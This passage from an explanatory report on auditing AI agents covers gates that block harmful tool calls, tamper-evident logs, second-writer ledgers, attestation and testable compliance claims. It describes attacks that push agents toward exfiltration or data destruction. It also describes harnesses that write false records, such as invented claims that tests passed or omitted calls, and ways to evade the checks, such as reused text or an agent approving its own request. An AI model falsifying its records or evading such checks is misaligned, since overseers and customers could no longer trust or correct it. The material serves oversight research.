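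Muruaga tested his design more severely by assuming that an attacker already controls the model. He inserted a harmful tool call directly into the run after the agent's first legitimate call, so the model's training could not block it. He used 609 combinations of task and attack from AgentDojo, a public benchmark for agents in simulated workplaces.

| Type of attack | Succeeded without the gate | Succeeded with the gate |
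|---|---|---|
| Sending data or money out | 75–100%, depending on the setting | 0% |
| Destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulating data | 90.5% | 12.1% |

The gate guards against data theft by forbidding combinations of actions. An agent may read confidential files or send external email, but not both in one session. This works only if the list of forbidden combinations is complete. In a second benchmark, the gate stopped all 544 attempts at data theft, but when Muruaga removed a single pair from the list, 39.9% succeeded. In the same benchmark, 60.4% of attacks that tried to do harm with a single permitted action succeeded, because the gate does not check the content of individual actions.

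The gate also stopped some legitimate work. Across 949 combinations of task and attack, the agent's completion rate fell by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 when the test simulated a person approving the actions that required it. Muruaga, an independent researcher, discloses that he is a founding member of the AIUC Consortium and contributes to the Cloud Security Alliance and OWASP, a software security organisation. He writes that AIUC-1 and the other two organisations' publications identify threats without specifying how to enforce protection at runtime.

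### What the delay and storage cost

The published delays are small, but they measure different things.

| Design | Added time per action | Test conditions | Does it include saving the record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis (Nian and colleagues) | Median 8.3 ms; 1% took over 23.1 ms | 1,000 calls in a row | Not among the steps listed |
| Bounded Agents (Muruaga) | Median 0.05 ms; 1% took over 0.24 ms | Idle computer with a laptop processor | No |
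| Proof of Execution (Rhodes and Kang) | Mean of about 2.7 ms | One machine, 1,000 trials | Yes, about 0.8 ms |
| VeriWeave Govern (Mohsenzadegan and colleagues) | Mean 10.4 ms | 110 requests, four at a time | Yes |

Muruaga's figure is the lowest mainly because it leaves out the network and the evidence store, which are the slow parts of recording before acting. Load also affects latency. When VeriWeave Govern handled 32 requests at a time, 5% of them took more than 109 ms. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026), whose author works for APort Technologies, reports a median of 53 ms over 1,000 decisions for a gate that also produces a signed record.

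These delays are all short compared with the 1 to 30 seconds a language model typically takes to respond, according to Nian and colleagues. An email agent's users would not notice them, though they could matter for an agent that makes thousands of quick calls in a row. A language model inside the gate adds a longer delay. Gemma averaged 1.34 seconds per case in the VeriWeave study, and a human reviewer may take hours to get to a message.

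A log that contains only fields and fingerprints takes little storage. Rhodes and Kang's standard eight-entry record takes about 1.1 KB after compression, so 10,000 runs a day for 30 days need about 330 MB. The documents and tool responses that an auditor needs to reassess a verdict can add ten to a hundred times as much.

### Rules about meaning

A gate can fail to enforce even a rule as definite as E-4, because an agent could write the account number in words, put it in a picture or split it between two messages. A rule like "Send nothing confidential" is even harder to enforce. Nian and colleagues regard it as an open problem which rules of this kind can be made checkable, and how many extra fields that would require.

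One approach is to label each file in advance. VeriWeave Govern's requests have a field for the data's classification, and the gate can deny any external transfer of data marked secret. The label must come from a source the agent doesn't control, such as the firm's file store. Otherwise the agent could mark a secret spreadsheet "public", and the gate would apply the rule correctly but fail to block the transfer.

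Another option is to replace the rule with a cruder one about actions. Muruaga's ban on reading confidential files and then sending external email would have blocked the spreadsheet without anyone having to open it. It would also block an ordinary email to a customer after the agent had read her confidential file, unless the firm had declared before the session that the task needed both actions. Crude categories also let some attacks through. Of the 18 attacks that got past his gate in AgentDojo, 14 used the same type of action as the user's own task. The fixed check in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) has a similar limit. It compares each call with a plan, without using a language model, and blocks tools that are outside the plan or called too early. If the plan included "email the supplier", the check would not block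 the spreadsheet based on the choice of tool.

The gate can also pass the question to a language model or a person. The firm can still store the answer before the action runs, along with the model's version and instructions or the person's name. The record proves what the model or person decided, but it is inconclusive evidence that the message contained nothing confidential.

### Training the model, or checking afterwards

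Ng and colleagues argue that training can't replace a gate. Training makes a model less likely to misbehave, while a rule that shell commands need approval applies to every command that reaches it, including ones unlike anything in the training data. Muruaga adds that a prompt telling the agent to "always ask before deleting" has the same weakness, because the model can ignore it. In a survey of 52 publicly reported incidents, Ng and colleagues judged that controls outside the model could have fully prevented 40 and reduced the harm in 11. They made these judgments in support of their own position and in hindsight, when the right control is easier to name.

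The argument is strong for actions that a rule can describe but weak for other actions. Most of the single-action attacks in Muruaga's second benchmark got through his gate, and a model that recognised them as harmful could have refused. Training is also the only one of these safeguards that affects how the agent chooses among permitted actions. Training and a gate work well together, as long as the firm doesn't cite the gate's records as evidence of how well the model was trained.

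Monitoring after the fact adds no delay, can use slower methods, and can connect events that a gate evaluates separately. Muruaga's gate doesn't consider actions from earlier sessions, so an agent could read a file in one session and email it in the next. A program that reviewed the week's logs might detect this, but only after the email had been sent, and nobody can reliably recall an email. Monitoring therefore suits actions that the firm can reverse. It is also a useful check on the gate, but it needs records as much as an auditor does.

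Nian and colleagues also tested how much can be recovered when there are no logs. Their method uses a secret key to subtly adjust a model's choice of words as it writes, so that someone with the key can later tell which agent wrote each passage of a joint text. With four to six agents, it attributed 82–87% of the text correctly. In a harder test, the researchers removed everything that identified the agents, and the method scored 22–24%, against 0–4% for other methods. The method works only if the firm set it up before the agents wrote anything. It also can't show whether the text complied with a rule. For the email of 14 April, it might identify the agent that wrote the covering note, but it couldn't show whether a gate had checked the attachment.

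## Whether a log can be trusted: hash chains, signatures and a second record

Even if the gate stores every verdict before it acts, the firm still holds the log. By the time the customer's lawyer asks for the entry of 14 April, the firm has had a month to edit it. Engineers have good methods for exposing such edits. An entry that was false from the start is harder to expose, because doing so requires a record somebody else wrote.

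### A chain of three entries

A fingerprint, which programmers call a hash, is a short code that a program computes from a piece of data. The same data always produce the same code, and in practice nobody can find different data that produce it too. In a hash chain, the program computes each entry's fingerprint from the entry's content and the fingerprint of the entry before. If H is the fingerprint function and *e*₁, *e*₂ and *e*₃ are the contents of three entries, then

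*h*₁ = H(*e*₁), *h*₂ = H(*h*₁, *e*₂), *h*₃ = H(*h*₂, *e*₃).

Suppose the email agent's gate logs three verdicts in a row. The fingerprints below are invented and much shorter than real ones. A fingerprint made with SHA-256, a common hash function, has 64 characters.

| Entry | Content | Fingerprint of the entry before | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A-20416, block, 10:31:40 | None | 4f2a |
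| 2 | A-20417, allow, 10:32:07 | 4f2a | 91c7 |
| 3 | A-20418, allow, 10:33:15 | 91c7 | d03e |

In May an employee changes "allow" in entry 2 to "refer", so that the gate seems to have passed the spreadsheet to a person. An auditor recalculates the fingerprint of entry 2 and gets, say, 6b58. Entry 3 still contains 91c7, so the two don't match. The auditor would also find a mismatch if the employee had deleted or moved entry 2.

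But an employee who can write to the whole log can repair the chain. He puts 6b58 into entry 3 and recalculates that entry's fingerprint, which becomes, say, 2ea9. The chain is consistent again, and the only sign of the edit is that it ends in 2ea9 instead of d03e. Removing entry 3 is even easier, because entries 1 and 2 form a valid chain without it. To catch either change, the auditor has to know how the chain ended before the edit, from a source the employee couldn't reach.

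### What a signature adds

A program signs an entry by combining it with a secret key to produce a code that anyone can check with a matching public key. Nobody can produce the code without the secret key. An intruder who gets into the log but doesn't have the key can therefore no longer repair the chain, and the lawyer can check the entries without relying on the firm's software.

Nian and colleagues rank these protections on a scale of four levels:

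| Level | Protection | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Anyone with access can change entries without detection |
| 1 | Append-only | The system prevents deletion and reordering, but no fingerprints bind the entries |
| 2 | Hash-chained | A change to one entry invalidates the links after it |
| 3 | Signed | Third parties can verify entries without relying on the original system |

Only two of the existing approaches surveyed had tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records. The scale ranks the type of protection but not who controls it. A firm that signs its log with its own key reaches level 3 but can still change an entry, rebuild the chain and sign everything again.

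### Short proofs from a Merkle tree

Proving that an entry belongs to a hash chain requires data for every later entry. If April's log has 10,000 verdicts and the lawyer wants proof that it includes a particular early one, the firm has to supply about 320 KB, even if it sends only a 32-byte fingerprint of each later entry.

A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter by combining fingerprints in pairs. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* gives an example with four records, whose fingerprints are A, B, D and F. The program computes C from A and B, and G from D and F. It then computes H, called the tree head, from C and G, so H depends on all four records.

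To prove that the third record is in the tree, the firm gives the lawyer the record and the fingerprints F and C. The lawyer computes D from the record, G from D and F, and H from C and G, then compares H with the tree head. For 10,000 verdicts, the proof needs at most 14 fingerprints, or 448 bytes. The firm doesn't have to hand over the other 9,999 entries, which contain other customers' data.

Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, designed a tree of this kind for a log whose keeper nobody trusts. Auditors can challenge the keeper to prove that a given event is still in the log and that the current log is consistent with the version they saw earlier. Doubling the number of entries adds only about one fingerprint to a proof. Their tests showed that the design was practical in 2009, handling more than 1,750 new events and more than 8,000 audits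 a second.

Browsers rely on the same idea. A certificate confirms a website's identity, so someone who wrongly obtains one can impersonate the site. The IETF, the internet's main technical standards body, has specified a system called Certificate Transparency that puts certificates in public logs. A site's owner can search these logs for certificates that nobody should have issued. Each log publishes signed tree heads and supplies both kinds of proof.

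### Why somebody else must hold the checkpoint

A checkpoint describes the complete state of a log at one time, for example by its tree head and number of entries. If only the firm keeps its checkpoints, it can replace them along with the log. If it instead sends one to an outside party every midnight, a comparison with the checkpoint sent at the start of 15 April will reveal any later change to the entries it covers. The firm could still have altered the 10:32 entry on 14 April before that midnight. More frequent checkpoints shorten this gap but can't close it.

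A dishonest firm could also keep two logs and send different customers checkpoints from different logs. The customers would find out only if they compared checkpoints. The IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), a draft design for website certificates, addresses this risk by having other parties check that a log is operating correctly and sign its state alongside the issuer. Those parties may also keep a full copy of the log.

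*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) combines these parts for AI agents. It chains the entries, groups them into Merkle trees and stores checkpoints on a blockchain, a shared public ledger that the agent's operator doesn't control. The paper claims that nobody can change, delete or reorder entries unnoticed under this design. It explicitly does not claim that every event reaches the recorder, and Zhao proves formally that no signature or checkpoint can ensure this.

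Crosby and Wallach's design has a related limit in that it protects only events logged before the log's keeper became dishonest. After that, the keeper can add false entries, and the tree will preserve them just as it preserves true ones.

### Sixteen frameworks and 28 false records

*Hearsay*, a 2026 preprint by researchers mostly at two Singapore universities, tested how much this limit matters for AI agents, whose harness usually writes the only record of what they did. It examined whether someone who wasn't present can check such a record.

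An audit of the source code of 16 agent frameworks, including OpenHands, Codex and Gemini CLI, found that none keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three keep an append-only log that the software writes about itself, one of them with its own checksum, and the other thirteen keep nothing suitable. A language model made these judgments and had to quote the relevant file and lines. A model from another company also found no independently checkable record and agreed on 15 of the 16 verdicts. People checked a sample of the audit's other findings but not this one. The audit left out Claude Code and other products without suitable public source code.

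The researchers also placed each framework on a ladder that ranks records by who writes them:

| Step | Record | Frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None that lasts, or one that the software rewrites or deletes in normal use | 14 |
| 1 | Append-only, by one writer, even with a checksum or hash chain of its own | 2 |
| 2 | Checked against a record by a second writer outside the software | 0 |
| 3 | The same, with a checkpoint held elsewhere | 0 |
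| 4 | A ledger that several parties keep | 0 |

A harness that signs its own log would reach the top of Nian and colleagues' scale but only step 1 of this ladder.

The researchers ran five of the harnesses on 14 programming tasks. Eight tasks reproduced faults from production incidents, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a public set of software problems. Each harness ran twice on each task, for at most seven minutes. The researchers then repeated the runs with models from two other companies.

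| Model in the agent | Harnesses | Runs | Unaltered records that would mislead a reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Aider, Cline, opencode, SWE-agent, mini-swe-agent | 140 | 4 of 140 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | The same five | 140 | 14 of 141, with one extra attempt |
| GPT-5.5 | Aider, SWE-agent, mini-swe-agent | 84 | 15 of 84 |

In a separate test, they gave Aider a hash chain over its own record and made it write a false record in each of 28 runs. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in the other 14 it added a claim, which the model had never made, that all the tests had passed. The hash chain verified on all 28 records, as it was bound to, because a chain is computed from whatever the harness writes. A buyer therefore can't treat a verified chain from a seller as proof of what an agent did.

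SWE-agent's records were incomplete even without interference. In 19 of its 28 runs with GPT-5.5, the saved record lacked tool calls the model had made. SWE-agent accepts only one call per reply. When GPT-5.5 sent several, SWE-agent rejected the reply and requested a single call, but saved neither the reply nor the rejection. It did the same when a call contained an argument it didn't accept. In all, 37 of the model's 412 calls (9%) were missing. The table counts only 15 misleading records because some of the smaller gaps fell below the automatic check's thresholds.

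Nearly all of the missing calls were requests the harness had refused, so these records mostly omitted attempts rather than completed actions. But attempts can matter in an audit. If the email agent had earlier asked to send the spreadsheet together with another message, and its harness had refused both and saved nothing, the lawyer would not know about that attempt.

### What readers notice

*Hearsay* tested whether a false record can be spotted by reading it closely. The study copied 115 records from the Claude runs and made one change to each copy, either removing a message, rewriting one or inserting a fake one. Three models and a panel of people then judged originals and copies one at a time, without knowing which they had.

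The last column of the table shows the share of flagged records that would actually be false, calculated from the study's rates and assuming that one record in ten is false.

| Reader | Altered copies flagged | Clean originals flagged | Flags that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% | 51% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% | 18% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% | 21% |
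| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% | 30% |

Gemini found the most alterations, but mainly because it flagged so many records. Claude raised few false alarms but missed half of the altered copies. The people did worse than Claude on both measures, but they were volunteers who knew the researchers, and trained auditors might do better.

The alterations were made carefully, and cruder ones would be easier to find. Before the test, the researchers repaired their editing program five times, until a Claude model shown both copies side by side picked the altered one in only 65 of 113 pairs, which is not clearly better than guessing. A DeepSeek model picked it in 70 of 115, so the edits did leave some traces.

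Readers had the most trouble detecting missing entries. When the researchers asked directly whether a record was faithful, Claude rejected 7 of the 14 Aider records that lacked a reply, but also 5 of 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek rejected 8 of 14 incomplete records and 11 of 14 faithful ones, so neither model could tell the two apart. Only Claude was better at detecting the invented claim about passing tests, rejecting all 14 records that contained it. DeepSeek rejected 11 of those 14, the same number as for faithful records.

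The records still helped identify what went wrong. With the harness's record, the three models identified the software fault in 74% to 91% of the Claude runs, against 17% or less from the finished code alone. Each model also had to quote the passages it relied on and say whether anything besides the agent's own words supported them. The models claimed such support 18 to 55 percentage points more often than a fixed rule found it. A model that reviews agents' logs can therefore explain a fault correctly and still overstate how well the log supports its explanation.

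### Comparing the record with a second one

A second writer is a party or component outside the audited system that keeps its own record of the same events. In *Hearsay*, it worked at the two points that a harness can't avoid, its exchanges with the model and its actions on the computer. The comparison went as follows:

1. The harness could reach the model only through a relay, which stored every request and reply in a ledger. Another program logged each process that started and each file that changed.
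2. After the run, a program split the harness's record into items, such as a piece of the agent's text, the arguments of a tool call or a tool's output.
3. The program searched the record for each item in the ledger. An item missing from the record was an omission.
4. It then searched the ledger for each item in the record. An item missing from the ledger was an invention or a rewrite.
5. It ignored a short list of differences that arise in normal use, such as notes that the harness writes itself.

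Both searches are necessary. In the test with Aider's false records, the search for omissions found all 14 missing replies, the search in the other direction found all 14 invented claims, and neither found any of the other kind. An auditor could use the same method on the email agent. If the harness's record showed the model saying it had checked the attachment, but the relay had stored no such reply, the auditor would know that the statement was invented.

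The researchers then tested the comparison on altered records that it had not seen before:

| Records | Inventions found | Rewrites found | Omissions found | Total | Clean records flagged in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek runs, five harnesses | 38 of 43 | 28 of 28 | 43 of 44 | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
| GPT-5.5 runs, three harnesses | 19 of 19 | 16 of 17 | 29 of 30 | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
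| GPT-5.5 runs, Cline and opencode, added later | 21 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 21 of 21 | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The single false alarm on the DeepSeek runs is too favourable, because the researchers wrote part of the list of normal differences after reading those records. With only the differences they had listed beforehand, the comparison flagged 37 of the 115 clean records. For the GPT-5.5 runs, they fixed the rules and the list before the first run, so zero false alarms on 84 records is better evidence. If those records were independent, this result would rule out a false-alarm rate above about 3.5% with 95% confidence, but they come from only 14 tasks, so the uncertainty is larger.

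Rules that never flagged anything would also produce no false alarms. To rule this out, the researchers compared 199 clean records with the ledger of a different run, and the program flagged every one.

### What the ledger misses

The comparison in *Hearsay* covers only what passes through the points where the second writer operates. The last tool output of a run isn't sent back to the model, so the relay has no copy of it. One of the two alterations missed in the first set of GPT-5.5 runs was in such an output, and it changed a failed test into a passed one. The comparison also doesn't check the prompts that the harness writes.

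A harness could also send the model the same false result that it writes in the record. The relay would then store the false result, and the two accounts would agree. The researchers built such a harness, which replaced the output of failed tests with a passing result before either the model or the record received it. In all 11 runs where this happened, the process log exposed the change because it still held the failed tests' exit codes. It raised no false alarms in 14 runs where the harness did not alter results.

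That code would help less with the email agent. A mail program returns the same code whether it sends the right spreadsheet or the wrong one, because it has run successfully either way. An auditor would need the mail server's own record, with fingerprints of the attachments, to find out what left the firm. None of these records would show whether the gate should have allowed the message.

An attacker who knows the rules can look for gaps in them, so the researchers gave a model the rules and the ledger and asked it to add one undetected falsehood to each of 100 records. Under the original rules, the comparison caught all 65 falsehoods that used new text but missed all 35 that reused something the agent had said elsewhere in the run. After a one-line repair, it caught all 50 attempts in the second round, but it also wrongly flagged 2 of 21 clean Cline records that the original had passed.

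The operator that runs the ledger could still tamper with it. In the study's database, the software that writes entries can't change or delete them, but the database's owner can remove that protection. The fingerprints also don't cover the time of each entry, so the owner could alter a time without breaking the chain. The researchers therefore compared the ledger with the model provider's own copies of the calls. For the first 84 GPT-5.5 runs, the provider returned copies of all 708 calls, and every one matched the ledger exactly. For the runs added later, it returned copies of only about three-quarters of the calls.

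All the tasks were short programming jobs, and one team operated everything. Agents that work for days, or that act mostly through online services, may leave records that are harder to compare.

### Costs and failed predictions

The main part of the second writer has only about 230 lines of code, and each record format needs 15 to 26 more. The relay added about 1.2 milliseconds to a typical model call. On the first 84 GPT-5.5 runs, the ledger took 1.08 times the space of the records it checked, but the version that *Hearsay* tested took 2.78 times. That version took more space because two of the harnesses rewrite their whole file at every step and the second writer kept every copy.

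As with the gate's log, privacy may be a bigger concern than storage, because the relay also stores every account number the agent reads. If an outside company keeps the ledger to make it more independent, that company receives the data too.

The researchers registered 59 predictions before their later experiments. Forty-five held, one held in part, 11 failed, and two depended on a prediction that had failed. Some of the failures affect how far the results can be trusted:

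- They expected the comparison to find at least 85% of inventions in Cline's later records and at least 90% of rewrites in opencode's. It found 8 of 10 and 5 of 7.
- The scoring program they had registered found only 3 of 8 omissions in opencode's records, because it misread the database format. The table's figure includes all eight, which the researchers found after they decoded the format properly.
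- They expected the ledger to need at most 1.1 times the storage of the records by their original measure, but it needed 1.4 times.
- They expected at least half of the runs with falsified test results to end with the fault unrepaired. The agent repaired it in 12 of 14.

Publishing these failures makes the successful results more credible. The failures also show that an auditor has to test a comparison program on each record format before relying on it.

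### Proving which code ran

The gate's record lists its software as version 3.1, but the gate generated that entry itself. Hardware attestation can provide evidence that doesn't depend on trusting the firm. It uses a trusted execution environment, the isolated area in which Jin and colleagues ran their guardrail. As in their system, the hardware signs a fingerprint of the software that loads there, and an outsider compares that fingerprint with an approved one. A chain of certificates links the signing key to the manufacturer.

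According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), a successful check establishes that the remote system started with the approved software in a genuine environment. The strength of this evidence depends on how well the environment is built, whether the list of approved fingerprints is up to date, and how far the outsider trusts the hardware vendor.

The system that Jin and colleagues built keeps the developer's agent private. The environment fingerprints the public guardrail before it receives the agent, so the user learns nothing about the agent's instructions. Generating responses and running the guardrails took 25% to 38% longer than on an ordinary server, and each signed document took another tenth of a second. The server cost about 18 times as much per hour as a small ordinary one, mainly because the protected area needs a lot of memory.

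The proof has gaps besides the guardrail's errors. In these tests, the guardrail model and the agent's model both ran on outside services. The signed document covered only the program that called them, so the user still had to trust those services to run the right models. The agent has no fingerprint, and if it can run commands inside the protected area, it may be able to bypass the guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest limiting the part the developer keeps private to text instructions that can't run as code.

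Attestation can also protect the test of a model. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, address a case in which a developer won't reveal its model and an auditor won't reveal its test questions, since the developer could otherwise train the model on them. The protocol works as follows:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test program and questions.
2. The developer and the auditor each check that the protected environment is genuine, then send it their material in encrypted form.
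3. The environment runs the test and releases a single overall result. It signs this result with fingerprints of the model, the test program and the questions, and publishes the signed document in a public log.
4. When someone later uses the model in another protected environment, that environment checks that the model has the same fingerprint. The user receives a signed link between the prompt, the answer, the model and its test result.

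The last step deals with evidence for a given day. Schnabl and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose operator has to show, after an accident, that the model in control at the time was the one auditors had tested. A certificate on a website can't show this, because the company may have replaced the model after the audit.

Their prototype ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on ordinary processors, with 500 prompts from each of three public tests. They compressed the model to fit it into the protected memory. The compressed model answered 51.4% of questions correctly on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on a graphics processor.

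| Set-up | Price per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Protected environment | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| Same number of processor cores, without protection | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| Graphics processor | $0.12 | 202 |

Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Most of the overhead came from using ordinary processors, and Schnabl and colleagues expect that graphics processors with built-in protection could reduce it to about five times. Their protocol also lets a developer prove that a compressed model came from a particular original, but the two can perform differently, as the test scores above show.

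An attested test result proves that a particular model got a particular score, but not that the test was good. Outsiders also can't check the individual answers for scoring mistakes, because the environment releases only one overall result.

For the email agent, attestation could show that version 3.1 of the gate examined the message of 14 April. An auditor with access to that version's code could then discover that it never opens attachments. But if the agent had sent another message through webmail, the protected environment would have signed nothing about that message, and every document it did sign would still be valid.

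Each of these proofs also requires trust in a company that makes or runs the hardware, which was Amazon in both prototypes. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the test on several vendors' systems, so that each party can choose which signature to trust. This makes a false result harder to pass off as real, but it also makes the model and the test questions more likely to leak, because a single compromised system would be enough to expose them.

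## Testing one claim: "a person approves every external email"

A second record can show that an agent's log is false or incomplete, but an auditor still has to decide what that means for a firm's claim. Zhao works through an example in which a firm's agent reads, summarises and emails the documents for one legal matter. The firm states that "a person approves every external email", and an auditor checks this against the records for March 2026. Zhao invented the records for teaching and ran no agent, so the example shows how to reason from evidence but not how often real firms would pass.

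### From a statement to a testable claim

The firm's statement is too vague to test. It doesn't define approval, give a period, or specify whether one approval can cover ten documents. Under Zhao's definition, a claim is auditable only if it specifies a policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and a decision rule. The auditor and the firm have to agree on these before anyone reads the records, because otherwise the firm could redefine "external" after seeing which emails fail.

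This firm routes approvals through an authorization server, a program that issues each permission as a signed grant. The rewritten claim is that every email in scope met policy P-7.

| Element | Entry for the March claim |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | P-7, version 3: each external email with an attachment must fall within a grant that names its recipient and the attachment's fingerprint. A signed-in person must have approved the grant before the agent sent the email |
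| Actions and period | Emails with an attachment that the agent sent to outside addresses, 1–31 March 2026 |
| Records and writers | The agent's log, written by the agent; the grant log, written by the authorization server; the delivery log, written by the mail gateway that every external email must pass |
| Decision rule | One of three verdicts, as below |

The three possible verdicts are:

- **Contradicted**, if the records establish that the agent sent an email in scope that violated P-7. Where the violation is a missing grant, the grant log must be complete for the relevant period.
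- **Supported**, if the evidence shows that the records include every email in scope and that each one met P-7.
- **Undecidable** in all other cases. The auditor then has to name the missing record.

The new claim is narrower than the old statement. One grant can list several documents for one recipient, so a person may approve a batch in one step. Emails without attachments are out of scope, so the agent could paste a whole document into a message and send it without approval, and the firm would still meet P-7. A customer who heard only that the claim was "supported" could easily miss this. Zhao advises firms to keep the completed worksheet with the public claim.

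### Five states of the evidence

Zhao varies the evidence in five ways. Zhao labels three of the emails tx-19, tx-23 and tx-31.

| Evidence | Finding on the email | Effect on the March claim |
|---|---|---|
| Settings only | None, because settings contain no emails | Undecidable |
| tx-19: three records agree | Meets P-7 | Counts towards support, but is not enough for it |
| tx-23: a confirmation in the chat window, but no grant | Violates P-7 | Contradicted |
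| tx-31: no grant in the surviving records, and part of the grant log lost | Undecidable | Prevents support |
| A fourth email that is missing from a signed log | Undecidable | Prevents support |

An auditor who sees only the settings can tell that the agent is able to email any domain, although its task involves only one outside lawyer, and that the firm has configured an approval step. The settings don't show what the agent sent in March or whether anyone used the approval step.

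Three records, each written by a different system, agree about one email sent on 4 March. At 10:02:11 the server logged that a user named Alvarez had approved a grant for one recipient and one attachment. The agent's entry for tx-19, at 10:02:14, contains that grant's number. A second later the gateway logged a delivery to the same recipient, and the fingerprint it computed from the attachment matches the one in the grant. To support the claim, the auditor would have to match every other delivery in March to a grant as well.

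On 6 March the agent emailed a document to a press address, and the gateway delivered it. The agent's log contains a confirmation from the chat window under Alvarez's account but no grant number, and the server's log contains no grant that covers the email. This email violates P-7 and therefore contradicts the claim for the whole month.

The agent's own software writes the chat confirmation, so the record shows only that this software logged one, though Alvarez may well have wanted to send the document. The finding also requires a complete grant log for the whole period in which someone could have issued the grant. If grants last 30 days, the log must go back to 4 February, because a gap in February could hide a valid grant. The log need not cover the time after the email was sent, because P-7 requires approval beforehand.

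**A lost log.** The agent's entry for tx-31 has no grant number and no correlation identifier, the code that links entries about the same action across logs. A storage migration destroyed the server's log for that hour. Someone may have approved the email then, so reporting a violation would be a mistake. Zhao would have the auditor report the lost log as a separate record-keeping failure.

The agent's log passes every signature and hash-chain check, but it contains only three emails with attachments, while the gateway shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The server holds no grant for that email. If the agent sent it and the grant log is complete, it is another violation, and if a person sent it, it is out of scope. If the gateway recorded which program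 sent the email, the auditor could use that record to find out whether the agent or a person sent it.

The evidence contradicts the claim because of tx-23 alone. A month with one violation gets the same verdict as a month with no approvals, because the claim covers "every" email. Zhao leaves out materiality, which financial auditors use to judge whether an error is large enough to matter. A firm that wants credit for near-perfect compliance should claim a rate instead. Suppose the gateway lists 200 emails, of which 197 meet P-7, one violates it and two are undecidable. The auditor could report that between 98.5% and 99.5% complied.

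### Two histories with the same records

Zhao proves that no rule can settle the undecidable cases unless the auditor gets more records.

Let *R*(*w*) be the records that a history *w* leaves behind, and let *V* be a rule that reads only those records. Suppose two histories leave the same records, so *R*(*w*₁) = *R*(*w*₂). The rule must then return the same verdict for both:

*V*(*R*(*w*₁)) = *V*(*R*(*w*₂)).

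If the claim is true in *w*₁ and false in *w*₂, "supported" would be wrong in *w*₂ and "contradicted" would be wrong in *w*₁, so a rule that is never wrong can only return "undecidable".

For example, suppose that in one history the agent sends emails *a* and *b*, both with valid grants, and logs them. In another, it also sends *c* without a grant and leaves it out of the log. The two logs are identical, so nobody can tell from the log which history occurred. The auditor can learn from the gateway's record that *c* was sent. If the auditor also has a complete grant log, they can tell that nobody approved it.

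### Three conditions for support

Zhao uses this argument to derive three conditions. Each proof starts from a history in which the claim is true and constructs another in which it is false, without changing any record the auditor reads.

**Coverage.** The auditor should check whether any independent record would show an external email that the agent sent without a grant and left out of its own log. If none would, the auditor can't support the claim. A gateway that logs every external email would provide such a record, unless the agent could bypass it by using webmail.

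**Approval tied to the exact arguments.** The arguments of a tool call are the details that determine its effect, here the recipient and the attachment. If the server's log shows only that Alvarez approved "send an email", the auditor can't tell whether Alvarez approved sending this document to this recipient. Each email doesn't need a separate approval, because an auditor can still check a batch approval that lists each document. Zhao warns that constant requests may lead people to approve automatically.

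Signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints can't show that a log is complete, because they cover only the entries the agent submits. If the agent leaves out an email, they all still verify, as the hash chain did on the false records in *Hearsay*.

The three conditions apply to supporting the claim. Contradicting it takes much less evidence, because a single external email without a grant makes it false. The auditor needs only evidence that the agent sent that email and a grant log that is complete for the relevant period. To support the claim for 200 deliveries, the auditor needs 200 matching grants and good evidence that the agent sent no other external emails. Meeting all three conditions still does not guarantee support, because Zhao proves only that they are necessary.

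### How realistic the assumptions are

The proofs assume that the audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, may omit actions but never invents them. Software can do both. *Hearsay* made a harness add a claim that the model had never made. The assumption matters for tx-23 because the account in the gateway's log is shared, and only the agent's own entry shows that the agent sent the email. A firm has little reason to invent a violation by its own agent, but an employee who had sent the document himself might, and the false entry would lead the auditor to wrongly contradict the claim. If the gateway recorded which program sent each email, the auditor would not have to rely on the agent's entry.

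The test also assumes that the independent writers are accurate and outside the audited party's control. In the example, the firm's identity team exports the grant log and its IT department exports the delivery log. That may be independent enough for an internal auditor checking one team's agent. A customer suing the firm would have more reason to doubt the records, since all three come from the firm's employees. Logs can also be wrong by accident, for example if a gateway drops entries when it is busy.

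Zhao also assumes that an approval from a signed-in account comes from the account's owner. That assumption fails if the agent can control Alvarez's browser, because the agent could then approve its own request and the server would log a valid grant. Even when Alvarez did approve the request, neither a confirmation nor a grant shows whether Alvarez read the document.

The proofs also require a rule that is never wrong, but auditors accept a small risk of error. Test emails to the auditor's own mailboxes, like those used to test a live gate, could support a weaker claim about how often the log loses an email. This test still needs a second writer, and the mailboxes serve as one.

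Zhao has not tested the method. The proposed test would start with complete records that contain known violations, then delete fields, entries or the independent record, and count how often auditors reach the right verdict.

### One missing field

Nian and colleagues prove a similar limit for individual rules. Suppose a rule needs a set of fields *F*, and the steps relevant to it are *s*₁ to *sₙ*. If *L*(*s*) is the set of fields that the log preserves about step *s*, an auditor can decide the rule only if

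*F* ⊆ *L*(*s*₁) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*sₙ*).

If even one field in *F* is absent from all of these steps, the condition fails and the rule is undecidable.

A single omission can affect many rules. Suppose a firm has five rules for its email agent:

1. Send only to approved recipients.
2. Never send an account number to anyone but the customer.
3. Never send an attachment to a new address.
4. Send nothing at night.
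5. Send no more than 100 emails a day.

If the log omits recipients, an auditor cannot decide whether rules 1 to 3 were followed for the emails they cover. Nian and colleagues propose measuring auditability by the share of rules that can be decided from the log. Here that share is 40%, however many entries the log has.

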